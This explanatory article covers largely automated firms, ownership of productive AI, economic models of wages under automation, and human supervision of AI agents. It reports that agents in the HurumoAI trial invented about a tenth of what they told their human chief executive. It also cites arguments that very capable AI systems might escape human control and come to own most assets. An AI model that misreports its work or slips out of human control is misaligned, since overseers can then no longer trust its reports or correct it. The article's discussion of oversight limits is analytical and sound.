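# Largely automated firms: human oversight and who owns productive AI

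## What a largely automated firm is, and why its ownership matters

A largely automated firm is one in which AI systems carry out most tasks, including some of the management, while people set its goals, check its work or own it. Most of those systems are AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by taking actions such as sending email, writing code or spending money. Economists and lawyers study such firms because most working-age households live mainly on wages, and a firm that needs few workers pays little in wages. They also want to know how much the remaining people would really decide.

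### One company at three stages

Take an invented company with 100 employees that sells accounting software to small businesses for $40 million a year.

At stage one, the staff use AI tools. A programmer asks an assistant to draft code, then reads and corrects it. A support worker edits a suggested reply before sending it. Managers still assign the work to people.

At stage two, 20 people supervise AI agents that write and test code, answer customers and send invoices. The head of support, who used to manage a dozen people, now reads a sample of the agents' replies, handles the cases they escalate and can switch them off. Someone in this position is a human controller, meaning a person who sets an AI system's goals and limits, checks its work and can stop it.

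At stage three, AI agents run the company's operations, including choosing features, prices and suppliers. The company has no employees. It has a five-person board and a somewhat larger group of shareholders. Some shareholders may be capital allocators, people who decide which firms or projects receive money but don't do or direct the work.

Microsoft (2025), which sells AI assistants and agents to companies, describes a similar sequence. It starts with an assistant for every employee, moves to agents that join teams and take on tasks under human direction, and ends with agents that run whole business processes while people set direction and check in as needed. In Microsoft's last phase, people still lead the company day to day, so it lies somewhere between stages two and three.

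A firm can also be at a later stage of automation in practice than on paper. In *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history offered as one possibility, not a prediction, many countries still require human directors, but those directors increasingly use AI systems to do much or all of their work.

### Augmentation and automation

AI augments workers when it raises what they can do, and automates their work when it does the task instead. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) illustrates the difference with hypothetical tools for aircraft maintenance. One uses helmet-mounted cameras and sensors to guide an untrained person through every step of a repair. Another recommends which tests to run, based on diagnostic data, photographs and notes from a trained mechanic. Both tools leave a person working on the aircraft, but only the second keeps the mechanic's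 training valuable.

The three economists expect AI to be more useful as a collaborator than as a replacement in most expert work, because an automating tool has to work almost flawlessly when nobody is there to catch its mistakes. A stethoscope or a laser level, by contrast, helps a skilled user even though it is imperfect. This argument weakens as AI systems make fewer errors. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that where full automation is expensive or unreliable, a profit-seeking firm automates part of the work and moves its staff to tasks that complement the machine. The example company could therefore stay at stage two for years, until the agents' price or error rate fell.

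Augmentation does not by itself protect jobs. Suppose AI tools let each of the 100 employees produce twice as much, and competition then halves the price of the software. If customers respond by buying twice as much, the company still needs 100 people. If they buy only 20% more, 60 people can do the work, and the other 40 lose their jobs even though no AI system took over a whole job.

The outcome here depends on how strongly purchases respond to price, which economists call the elasticity of demand. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs write in *Transformative AI and Firms* that augmentation can raise wages and employment when demand is elastic, but that one augmented worker may replace many colleagues when demand is inelastic. The Brookings (2026) summary table for the work of Acemoglu and his co-authors accordingly lists the effect of labour-augmenting technology on workers as ambiguous. It lists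 only technology that creates new tasks as clearly good for workers, giving the example of Ethernet and fibre-optic cabling, which required new expertise.

Losses may also fall unevenly within the firm. In the model in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), entry-level employment can shrink at first whether a firm uses AI to automate work or to augment workers. A firm that automates hires fewer but more knowledgeable juniors, because they have to check the AI's output. A firm that augments can hire less-skilled juniors, because the AI fills gaps in their knowledge, but it still needs experts to correct errors. If automation becomes capable and reliable enough, the experts' oversight can become redundant too, which would move the firm from stage two to stage three.

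Usage records provide little information about any of this. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, classed 52% of conversations on its chat service in November 2025 as augmentation and 45% as automation. Those figures count conversations, so an employee who works closely with an AI system all day adds to the augmentation figure even if the employer has just dismissed half the team.

### What a firm is, and what its owners hold

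In *Ownership and Organizational Form*, Hansmann (2006) treats the firm as a contracting entity, a single party that makes agreements with everyone else. The example company has 100 employment contracts, a bank loan, a contract for computing services and a few thousand customer subscriptions. At stage three the employment contracts have ended but the others remain, so the firm still exists, because this definition does not require it to employ anyone.

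The blog post *the ownership of firms* (2018) sets out Hansmann's theory that a firm's owners are the people with the formal rights to control it and to take its profits. Those profits are what is left after the firm has paid its suppliers, workers and lenders. At stage one they are $9 million a year.

The right to control is the right to decide whatever contracts leave open. The economist Oliver Hart gives the example of Fisher, a car-body maker, in *An economist's perspective on the theory of the firm*. If Fisher's contract with its customer does not set the speed of the production line, Fisher's owner sets it. In the software company, the loan contract sets the repayments, but no contract settles whether agents should replace the support team, so the owners decide, usually through a board they elect.

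The same people normally hold both rights. If the company's founders hold 60% of the shares, they receive $5.4 million of a $9 million profit and can outvote the other investors. A company can separate the rights, for example by selling shares without votes. Nobody may take a nonprofit organisation's surplus, so it has no owners under Hansmann's definition.

In practice, large listed companies separate the right to profits from control. According to FindLaw, a legal reference site, shareholders have a claim to the profits but no direct control over management, while managers have control but own little of the company. Commentators usually attribute this to free-riding, because a small shareholder who spends time watching the managers does all the work but shares the benefit with every other shareholder.

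Stage three would widen that gap. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* imagines a company in which copies of a single AI system do every job, including management. Patel argues that such a company would avoid the problem of employees pursuing their own aims, since the copies would share one goal. The problem would instead arise between the AI managers, who would know everything about the business, and the outside shareholders, who would know "roughly nothing". Patel gave a 25% chance that the essay roughly describes such firms. Its claim that the copies would share the company's goal is also a large assumption.

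The owners might even become impossible to find. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) considers an automated newsletter that runs without managers. Owners today usually identify themselves because they want the profits. But an owner who wanted the newsletter's services without the tax bill could renounce ownership and keep using it. The paper takes this possibility from an argument by Cowen, who also suggests that nobody owns an agent that another agent created without instructions.

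### Where the money goes

At stage one, the example company sells $40 million of software and buys $10 million of goods and services from other firms. Economists call the difference, $30 million, its value added. The company pays $20 million of this in wages and benefits and $1 million in interest to the bank, which leaves $9 million in profit for its owners. The labour share is the part of value added that pays for work, here $20 million out of $30 million, or 67%. The capital share is the part that goes to owners of assets, here the $9 million of profit and $1 million of interest, or 33%.

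The figures below follow the invented company through the stages. They assume constant sales and leave out taxes and the wear on equipment.

| $ million a year | Stage one: staff use AI tools | Stage two: 20 people supervise agents | Stage three: people only own the firm or sit on its board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Paid to AI suppliers | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Paid to other suppliers | 9 | 9 | 9 |
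| Value added | 30 | 25 | 24 |
| Wages and board fees | 20 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Interest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Profit | 9 | 19 | 22.5 |
| Labour share | 67% | 20% | 2% |
| Capital share | 33% | 80% | 98% |

Between stages one and two, the wage bill falls by $15 million. The company's owners gain $10 million of that and its AI suppliers receive the other $5 million, so it also matters who owns the suppliers. Because the suppliers use part of their income to pay their own staff, a country's labour share would fall by less than this company's.

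Estimates of labour's share depend heavily on what counts as income. The official US series, on FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* page, divides labour compensation by output. It put labour's share at 53% in the second quarter of 2026, and in the third quarter the share was 1.6% lower than a year earlier. DiSalvo and York (2026), economists at the Tax Foundation, a think tank, object in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* that the other 47% includes taxes and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, which no owner receives. After removing both, they find that employees' pay made up 68.3% of net income; profits, interest and rent made up 22.6%; and the mixed earnings of the self-employed and partnerships made up the remaining 9.1%. The share going to profits, interest and rent was about 13% in the late 1940s. Its largest recent jump came in 2020 and 2021, before generative AI tools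 were on the market, so AI cannot explain that jump.

Economic rent is income above what is needed to keep an asset or worker in its current use. Suppose the owners have $50 million invested in the software company and could earn 8% on it elsewhere. A profit of $4 million a year would be enough to keep them invested, so $5 million of the $9 million profit at stage one is rent. The company may earn this rent because customers find it troublesome to move their accounts to another program. Workers can also earn rent. A programmer who is paid $250,000 but would stay for $200,000 earns $50,000 in rent.

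At stage two the owners' rent rises to $15 million, but it lasts only if something keeps rivals from doing the same. Otherwise, competitors can automate and cut their prices, and the gain passes to customers. Chatterji and his co-authors expect this even for a lone founder with a staff of AI agents, because others could copy the arrangement at almost no cost. A patent, private data or control of a leading AI model could prevent the copying.

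### Two questions and three answers

These figures raise two questions. The first is whether the people who remain control anything. The 20 supervisors at stage two answer for work that 100 people used to do, and they may not have time to read more than a sample of it. The five board members at stage three hold every formal power, but they learn about the business from reports that the AI systems write.

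The other question is what people will live on if wages shrink. If the 100 employees had owned the company in equal shares, each would receive $225,000 a year at stage three without working there, compared with $290,000 in pay and profit at stage one. Employees without shares would receive nothing from the company.

The loss of wages can also come back to the firms. In the model in *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a firm either keeps a team of size ℓ or automates and keeps (1 − d)ℓ workers, where d is the share of the team that it displaces. For the example company ℓ is 100 and d is 0.8 at stage two. A firm that keeps its team earns

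b<sub>H</sub>M − wℓ,

a return in proportion to the size of the market, M, minus the wage bill at wage w. Workers' wages help to pay for what firms sell, so M shrinks as more firms automate. Each firm is too small to affect M and ignores its own contribution to the decline. A force in the other direction is that lower employment also lowers w, which makes a human team cheaper to keep.

People who write about the loss of wage income have proposed or feared three broad outcomes. One is broad ownership, in which many people hold claims on the profits of productive firms through personal shares, employee ownership or a public wealth fund. A public wealth fund is a state-owned fund of shares and other assets whose returns pay for dividends or services. Universal basic capital (UBC), one version of broad ownership, gives every person income-earning assets such as shares, often with limits on selling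 them.

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. It doesn't change who owns shares in firms. The state funds it, for instance by taxing profits.

In the third outcome, a few firms or a state collect the returns and owe the public no fixed part of them. The software company's $22.5 million would go to its founders and investors, or to a government that had taken over their shares, and other people would depend on what those owners chose to spend or give away.

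These schemes affect who controls firms as well as who receives income from them. In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Trammell and Ho (2026) rank them by how much power over capital they give citizens. With UBI, citizens influence firms only by electing lawmakers, who can tax and regulate companies that do business in their territory. A public fund also votes as a shareholder, and it keeps receiving dividends if the company moves abroad. UBC gives those votes and dividends to individuals. Trammell and Ho add that the ranking is not strict, because a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more say over firms than millions of scattered small holdings would.

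### Kinds of evidence

No economy has reached stage three, so all the evidence is indirect. Economic models work out what would follow from stated assumptions, and their value depends on whether those assumptions turn out to be true. Company law and policy proposals are easy to read, but a statute requiring a human director does not show how much that director decides. Records of public funds, employee-owned firms and cash payments cover real people and real money, but they come from economies where most adults could still earn a wage.

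Field data on current AI use are plentiful but skewed. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) links survey responses from about 9,700 Claude users to their sessions, but people in computer and mathematical occupations make up roughly 30% of respondents and only 4% of US employment.

The closest examples of largely automated firms are small trials in which AI agents run a business. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, reports that the journalist Evan Ratliff staffed a start-up, HurumoAI, almost entirely with agents and served as its chief executive alongside an AI co-chief. Ratliff estimated that a tenth of what the agents reported was invented, and by May 2026 the company had earned nothing. HurumoAI was at stage two because a person was in charge and had to sort true reports from false ones. A trial nearer to stage three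 was still a plan in July 2026, when PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) described how the start-up Skyfall AI intended to buy a company and give an AI system real authority to double that company's revenue.

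## Economic models of wages when AI can do most work

When the invented software company shrinks from 100 employees to 20, the other 80 have to find work elsewhere. What they can earn depends on how much the rest of the economy still needs people. Economists can't learn this from a single firm's accounts, so they study it with models of a whole economy.

### Tasks, machines and two effects on wages

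Most of these models treat production as a large set of tasks done by people or machines. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank the tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet needs very little, and walking over uneven ground needs a great deal. At any time, both machines and people can do the tasks below a certain boundary, and only people can do those above it. Automation moves the boundary upwards.

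Automating a task affects wages in two ways. The displacement effect lowers them, because people who used to do that task move into the remaining tasks, where each extra worker adds less output. The productivity effect raises them. Machines are usually more plentiful than workers, so firms can do more of the automated task, which increases total output and makes the work that only people can do more valuable.

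The table follows one of Korinek and Suh's examples, in which machines can do ten times as much work as people, and doing more of one task only poorly makes up for doing less of another. Output and the wage both equal 1 when people do all the work.

| Tasks machines can do | Machine work per automated task | Human work per remaining task | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
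| 50% | 20 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 83% | 12 | 5.9 | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 90% | 11.1 | 10 | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% | 11 | 11 | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise almost sevenfold while people concentrate on a shrinking set of tasks that limits everything else. Wages then fall by 85% as machines take over another 8% of tasks. When 91% of tasks are automated, people do as much work on each remaining task as machines do on each automated one. People are no longer scarce, so a worker earns only what a machine doing the same work would earn, even though 9% of tasks still require a person.

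The example keeps the number of machines fixed. With 100 times as much machine work as human work, the last row would be at 99% instead of 91%. Whether wages collapse therefore depends partly on how fast investors build machines.

### How the elasticity of substitution divides income

An older and simpler approach leaves out the individual tasks. It starts from the elasticity of substitution, written here as s, a number for how easily machines replace workers. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, s is 2. When s is constant,

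capital income ÷ labour income = c × (K/L)<sup>(s − 1)/s</sup>,

where K is the quantity of capital, L is the quantity of labour and c is a constant that depends on technology.

If K/L rises tenfold, owners have ten times as many machines per worker to rent out, but the rent on each machine falls relative to the wage. When s is 0.5, the relative rent falls to a hundredth of its old level, so the ratio of capital income to labour income falls to a tenth. When s is 2, the relative rent falls only to about a third, so the ratio rises to about 3.2 times its old level.

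Suppose capital starts with 40% of national income, so that the ratio of capital income to labour income is 40/60, or 0.67.

| s | Ratio after K/L rises tenfold | Capital share after a tenfold rise | Capital share after a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 6% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 2.11 | 68% | 87% |

In this formula, extra machines raise the wage at any finite value of s, because each worker has more equipment to use. When s is above 1, the income of machine owners rises faster than wages, so the labour share falls even though pay rises.

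Most estimates from past economies put s below 1. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a meta-analysis with a mean of 0.3 and two recent studies that find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) cites a review of 2,419 estimates, which finds that machines do not easily replace labour, a result that is very robust for the United States. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that s has historically been above 1, but Trammell and Patel reject this view, partly because it would make the long stability of the capital share a coincidence.

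Computers fit the low estimates. A chip today holds 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet Jones and Tonetti show that the share of US business income going to information technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that its owners received a smaller share of income even as its quantity grew enormously.

All these estimates come from economies in which most machines needed people to run them. As Trammell and Patel put it, a third hammer is of little use to people with only two hands. A robot that can swing its own hammer removes that limit, so s could rise above 1. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) model this change in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. In their model, while AI is a tool, the elasticity between human and AI thinking is below 1, and AI's share of income shrinks towards zero as AI becomes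 abundant. Once AI can do every essential task, the elasticity is above 1, and the owners of computers and robots eventually collect nearly all income.

Even a low elasticity would not protect workers if machines kept taking over human tasks. The formula holds c fixed, but automation changes c. In Korinek and Suh's example, the elasticity between tasks is only 0.2, and labour's share still falls to 9%.

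### Models in which the labour share vanishes

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages depend mainly on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If there is, perhaps because a brain can perform only so much computation, machines can eventually do even the hardest task. Wages then fall to what it costs to have a machine do the same work, however much people save and invest. If there is no limit, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment.

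With one model's parameter values, machines and output can grow by 18% a year in the long run. If the fraction of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1% a year, wages grow by 2% a year, much as they have in rich countries. Faster automation raises wage growth until that fraction shrinks by 9% a year. Beyond 9%, investment lags behind and wage growth slows, and above 18%, wages collapse.

In their simulations, if machines master all tasks over 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before the process is complete. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse there too, then start to recover around year nine, when investors have built enough machines to make labor scarce relative to machines again.

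The outlook for wages is worse when a model includes a fixed resource such as minerals. If the resource's owners receive 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years and labor stops being scarce after 25 years, even at the modest historical pace of automation.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that a finite amount of computing can replicate any kind of human work and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He concludes that labour's share of income falls toward zero. His model separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which need not. In his model, machines eventually do all bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work, but only because it isn't worth using computing to do it.

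When computing can do a person's work, its cost sets a ceiling on that person's wage. If the computing that replicates an accountant's work rents for $30,000 a year, no employer would pay an accountant more than that. An accountant who asks for $20,000 would still find work, because hiring a person frees computing for other uses. The ceiling stays roughly constant while output grows along with computing, so labour's share of income tends to zero.

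According to Restrepo, a human brain performs an estimated 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, and all the world's computers together perform about 10<sup>21</sup>. Eight billion brains would therefore perform at least 80,000 times as many operations as those computers. Unless AI systems can do a person's work with far less computing than a brain uses, today's economy is a long way from one in which labor's share of income vanishes, even if every premise holds.

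He also finds that workers as a group end up earning more than they did before AGI. He imagines moving 1% of workers into a zone without AI, where they produce what they used to. If that raised total output, a competitive economy would already have done it, so those workers must earn at least as much outside the zone. However, the proof starts from an economy with no computing, and it fails if the zone needs land or another scarce resource that the AI economy also uses. The last row of the table above fits the result, since the wage there equals its level before any automation, though it is 85% below its peak.

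Restrepo expects the path of wages to depend on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, total wages rise smoothly while people move between tasks. If it is software, firms adopt each new method immediately, and the pay for a skill drops suddenly when machines can do the last task that uses it.

Trammell and Patel assume that AI and robots will permanently push the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1. Adding robots would then reduce the return on each one only slightly, and the capital share would rise towards 100%. Their main concern is inequality. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If income came only from assets and everyone held the same mix of them, income would become as unequal as wealth. They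 expect it to become even more unequal, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, which would gain little from automation.

From there inequality could keep growing, since rich people tend to save more and earn higher returns. If two fortunes start out equal and one grows by 6% a year while the other grows by 4%, the first will be 2.6 times as large after 50 years. In the past, capital accumulation slowed this process by lowering returns and raising wages. Trammell and Patel think full automation would end that effect. It would also end the main way poor countries catch up, which is to import equipment that makes underused workers more productive.

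### Replies to Trammell and Patel

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that the capital share may rise but doubts that it would approach 100%, and he calls a labour share of zero a "knife-edge". He points out that investors add machines only while the return covers the loss of value from wear and obsolescence, plus the 3% to 5% a year that savers want in return for waiting to spend. An AI server that loses 30% of its value each year therefore has to earn 33% to 35%. Fast progress in AI raises the required return because it makes old equipment obsolete sooner. If returns fall below that level, accumulation stops, and the capital share might settle at 60% or 70%.

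That label is too strong for some of the models. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, a unit of capital produces 50% of its own value each year, and the hurdle for further accumulation is 14%. Accumulation would stop only if capital lost more than 46% of its value a year. But the 50% is an assumption, and Albrecht's argument is stronger when land or minerals are scarce. In Korinek and Suh's version with a fixed resource, returns fall until they meet the hurdle, and labour keeps a small share of income.

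Restrepo argues that a worker who can replace a machine is still worth what the machine costs. Labour therefore does not become worthless just because machines are perfect substitutes for people, contrary to what Albrecht writes.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, makes a different objection in *Dos Capital*. He agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises, but says they leave several of them unstated. These are that people remain the main owners of capital, that they stay in control of AI systems far more capable than themselves, and that governments keep enforcing property rights at any scale. He argues that if AI systems could own assets, they would end up with nearly all of them. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also finds it implausible that such powerful systems would remain subject to human control and the property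 law of 2025.

If those premises do hold, Mowshowitz is less worried about inequality among people, because a very small tax would let everyone live well, provided someone could still collect it. The economic model does not rebut either point, because it assumes human ownership.

### Models in which wages keep rising

Jones and Tonetti build their model around weak links, tasks without which the rest of production is worth little. In an economy with ten tasks, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them and equal output of each, if machines do nine tasks and people do one, workers receive 10% of income. If the machines become twice as productive, total output rises by only 82% because the human task holds it back, and workers' share rises to 18%. If the machines become 100 times as productive, output rises to about nine times its starting level, near the tenfold limit for infinitely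 productive machines, and workers receive 92% of income.

People earn high wages for the bottleneck task only while machines can't do it. Once machines can, the wage falls to the machine's cost, as in Korinek and Suh's model. Korinek and Suh, like Jones and Tonetti, assume that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Their results differ mainly because Korinek and Suh study economies close to full automation, while Jones and Tonetti ask how long it would take to get there.

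Jones and Tonetti fit their model to US data going back to 1950 and use it to project future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060. Their historical estimates are weakly supported because they measured which tasks machines had taken over by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic".

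Jones expects the large gains to come only once the vast majority of weak links are gone. He writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers can invert matrices quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) attributes the gap between economists' growth forecasts and those of AI researchers largely to this emphasis on bottlenecks. The matrix example is weaker support for the model than the historical data on computers, because it depends on what AI systems can decide for themselves, which is changing fast.

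Caselli and Manning (2017) prove in *Robot Arithmetic* that new technology raises the average wage if the goods firms invest in, such as machines, do not become more expensive relative to the goods people consume. According to most data, machines have become cheaper. The extra output from new technology is divided between machine owners and workers. When machines get cheaper, competition between their owners pushes down the rent on existing machines, and the rest of the gain goes to workers.

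Their proof requires competitive markets, a constant interest rate, and production that doubles when all inputs double. A $100,000 machine that loses 10% of its value a year costs a firm $15,000 a year when the interest rate is 5%. If the machine's price halves, the annual cost falls to $7,500, and workers can gain. But if the interest rate also rises to 20%, the cost returns to $15,000 and the gain goes to people with money to lend. This is a serious problem for the result near full automation, because the return on capital rises steeply in Korinek and Suh's simulations. Workers could also lose if firms gained more power to raise prices, or if robots needed a rare mineral whose owners captured the benefit.

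The average wage can rise while many workers lose. Caselli and Manning show that everyone gains if workers can move freely between occupations, since pay in different jobs then rises and falls together. This result does not apply to a translator who cannot retrain. In their 2017 paper, they also conclude that technology cannot lower every group's wage at once, but in the 2019 journal version they call that outcome unlikely instead of impossible.

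### A preference for human service

People may also choose to keep some tasks human after machines can do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If enough of these jobs remain, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing even when full automation is technically possible.

Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer human service if machines were much better. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best human ones, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour. He asks whether parents would refuse better AI care for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. In his model, enough computing makes up for the missing human touch, so the wage ceiling still applies.

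The argument is stronger for medicine, where patients mostly want a result, than for a wedding or a football match, where the presence of people is part of what customers buy. If no amount of computing can replace that presence, Restrepo's first premise is false for that kind of work. Whether such work would keep the labour share high then depends on how much of their income people spend on it. Patel, quoted by Mowshowitz, doubts that such services would limit growth elsewhere and sees no reason why sports and restaurants would delay the construction of vast energy projects in space.

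### Assumptions and dates

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) shows that small changes in assumptions can reverse a model's conclusion. In one scenario, automation makes old equipment obsolete, pushes workers into lower-skilled jobs and enriches a narrow group of owners, and both consumption and the capital stock fall. With larger productivity gains, less obsolescence and broader ownership, both rise. Reversing only the assumption about skills also raises consumption substantially. Based on a comparison with current US data, Bayraktar places the economy near the boundary between the two scenarios.

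Economists choose the dates that go into these models, so the models cannot predict them. Korinek and Suh's 20 years and five years come from a forecast by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Korinek and Jones, whose separate models reach very different conclusions, later worked with other co-authors on *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), published by an institute of Anthropic. The paper runs three paths of AI progress up to 2030 through one model. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030. The extreme path produces very different results because it assumes much more capable AI.

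Evidence about which assumption is true has to come from outside the models. If AI were turning machines into close substitutes for people, the share of income going to computing, which has fallen since 2000, should rise as the quantity of computing grows. Trammell and Patel suggest that another sign would be a change in how economies grow. The richest economies have grown at a roughly steady pace for centuries, but once labour no longer holds production back, each advance in technology could permanently raise the growth rate.

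## What people would still do: theories of supervision and capital allocation

The economic models treat human labour as a quantity and don't specify what the remaining people would do. In the invented software company, those people are the 20 supervisors at stage two and the five board members at stage three. Theories of their work differ mainly on whether people must direct and check AI systems or other AI systems could do that too.

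### A firm with no jobs for people

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel describes a firm in which people have no jobs. Firms today are short of outstanding staff, who take decades to train and can work on only one thing at a time. A firm with an AI system as skilled as its best engineer could run as many copies as it could afford computing for. It could also copy a whole team that works well together and put the copies on a thousand projects at once.

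Patel expects copying to change management even more than other work. Google's chief executive can't follow what 200,000 employees are doing and relies on filtered reports. An AI chief executive could run that many copies of itself at once, replace the company's 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and answer every customer. The copies would pass what they learned back to a central system, which might use $100 billion of computing a year to compare strategies. A person in this chain would slow it down, because the copies would have to summarize what they knew and wait for someone to read it.

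Patel still sees a need for one outside check. Following the writer Gwern Branwen, he argues that planning inside a company needs a slower but unbiased measure of success, which in a market economy is profit. A company that grows too large risks drifting away from what its customers want.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that shared knowledge is purely an advantage. If 30,000 human managers read a new tax law, some of them will probably notice if head office has misread it. Copies of one system may all misread it in the same way, and the mistake won't show up in profits until the firm is fined.

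### Controlling AI as the main human job

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people to stay in charge. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as a technology like electricity, the car and the internet (Thompson 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*). In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan predicts that most human tasks will eventually be about specification and control, which means telling AI systems what to do and keeping them within limits.

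Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, uses software engineering to explain the mechanism. Engineers first decide what to build, then write and debug the code, then deliver it, which includes testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. AI mainly speeds up the second step, which was perhaps a third of the work. If that step took no time and the rest stayed the same, a team would get 1.5 times as much done. Narayanan argues that the other two steps are growing, so engineers increasingly resemble crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting.

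He also expects the change to be slow. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little until they had rearranged the whole factory, which took 40 years. Demand can also grow as work gets cheaper. Narayanan says AI translation was almost as good as human translation nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable.

The weakest point of this mechanism is that it doesn't explain why deciding and delivering would remain human work. Sailors moved from rowing to steering because engines couldn't steer, but AI agents can also write specifications and run tests. The post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* similarly objects that people relied on brain power when machines replaced muscle power, and that it is unclear what they would contribute once machines replace brain power too. Narayanan answers that AI does best on tasks with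 a clear test of success, and that there is no such test for deciding what counts as success.

His other answer is political. He calls a future in which AI systems own and run companies "already dystopian", whether or not those systems behave as intended, and wants policy to prevent it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, he and Kapoor describe their thesis as "as much a prescription as a prediction". They also believe that people can control AI without a scientific breakthrough, a view that the post *AI is not normal technology* calls deeply wrong. Their theory describes a role that people could keep if firms and governments chose to protect it. It leaves open how many people would have that role, since one crane operator does the work of many labourers.

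### Cheap work and scarce checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give an economic reason for people to remain in largely automated firms. They argue that the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper and data accumulate, while the cost of checking the result falls slowly because it depends on human time and experience. They use this difference to explain why the first popular AI products made chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds.

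The two costs divide work into four zones. The examples here come from the invented software company.

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone: invoices that must match orders | Runaway Risk Zone: a five-year pricing strategy |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone: repairing a customer's equipment on site | Pure Tacit Zone: settling a feud between the founders |

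As AI improves, work moves from the bottom row to the top, and much of it falls in the Runaway Risk Zone. Catalini and his co-authors see three roles for people. Some would check the agents' work and accept liability for it, some would settle conflicts between values that no numerical target captures, and some would work on problems so new that no data exist. People in a firm would set the aims and vouch for the results, and machines would do the work in between.

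The three economists consider this arrangement unstable. People learn to judge work by doing routine tasks themselves, so a firm that automates its junior jobs stops training the people who would later check its work. The paper cites a study that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Experienced staff also make themselves replaceable when they record what they know as training data.

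### How much one person can check

Suppose the software company's agents complete 4,000 items a day, such as invoices, support replies and code changes, and 2% of them, or 80, contain an error. One person can check 40 items a day, at 12 minutes each. If that person picks items at random, they check 1% of the work and catch an average of 0.8 errors a day. On 45% of days they find none. Checking everything would take 100 people, as many as the company employed at stage one.

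The checker catches more errors by looking where they are likely. Say a screening program marks 200 items as risky, and these contain 48 of the 80 errors. Checking 40 of the 200 catches 9.6 errors on average, 12 times as many as random checking. But the program has to predict where errors tend to occur. Narayanan points out that an agent with 70% accuracy may succeed every time on the same 70% of tasks, or may fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task. Targeted checks help with the first kind of agent but hardly at all with the second. When his team tested models released over about two years, accuracy rose steeply, but reliability, which includes this kind of consistency, rose by only five to ten percentage points.

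Agents can also check one another. Suppose a reviewing agent reads all 4,000 items and catches 90% of the errors, which the company then corrects, leaving eight. A second, equally skilled reviewer whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's would leave 0.8 on average.

But reviewers that use the same model may share blind spots, which is why Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence. If half of the 80 errors come from a misunderstanding that every agent shares, adding reviewers will not bring the total below 40.

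| Method | Errors caught per day | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| One person checks 40 random items | 0.8 | 79.2 |
| One person checks 40 of the 200 risky items | 9.6 | 70.4 |
| One reviewing agent, no shared blind spots | 72 | 8 |
| Two reviewing agents, no shared blind spots | 79.2 | 0.8 |
| One reviewing agent, half the errors shared | 36 | 44 |
| Two reviewing agents, half the errors shared | 39.6 | 40.4 |

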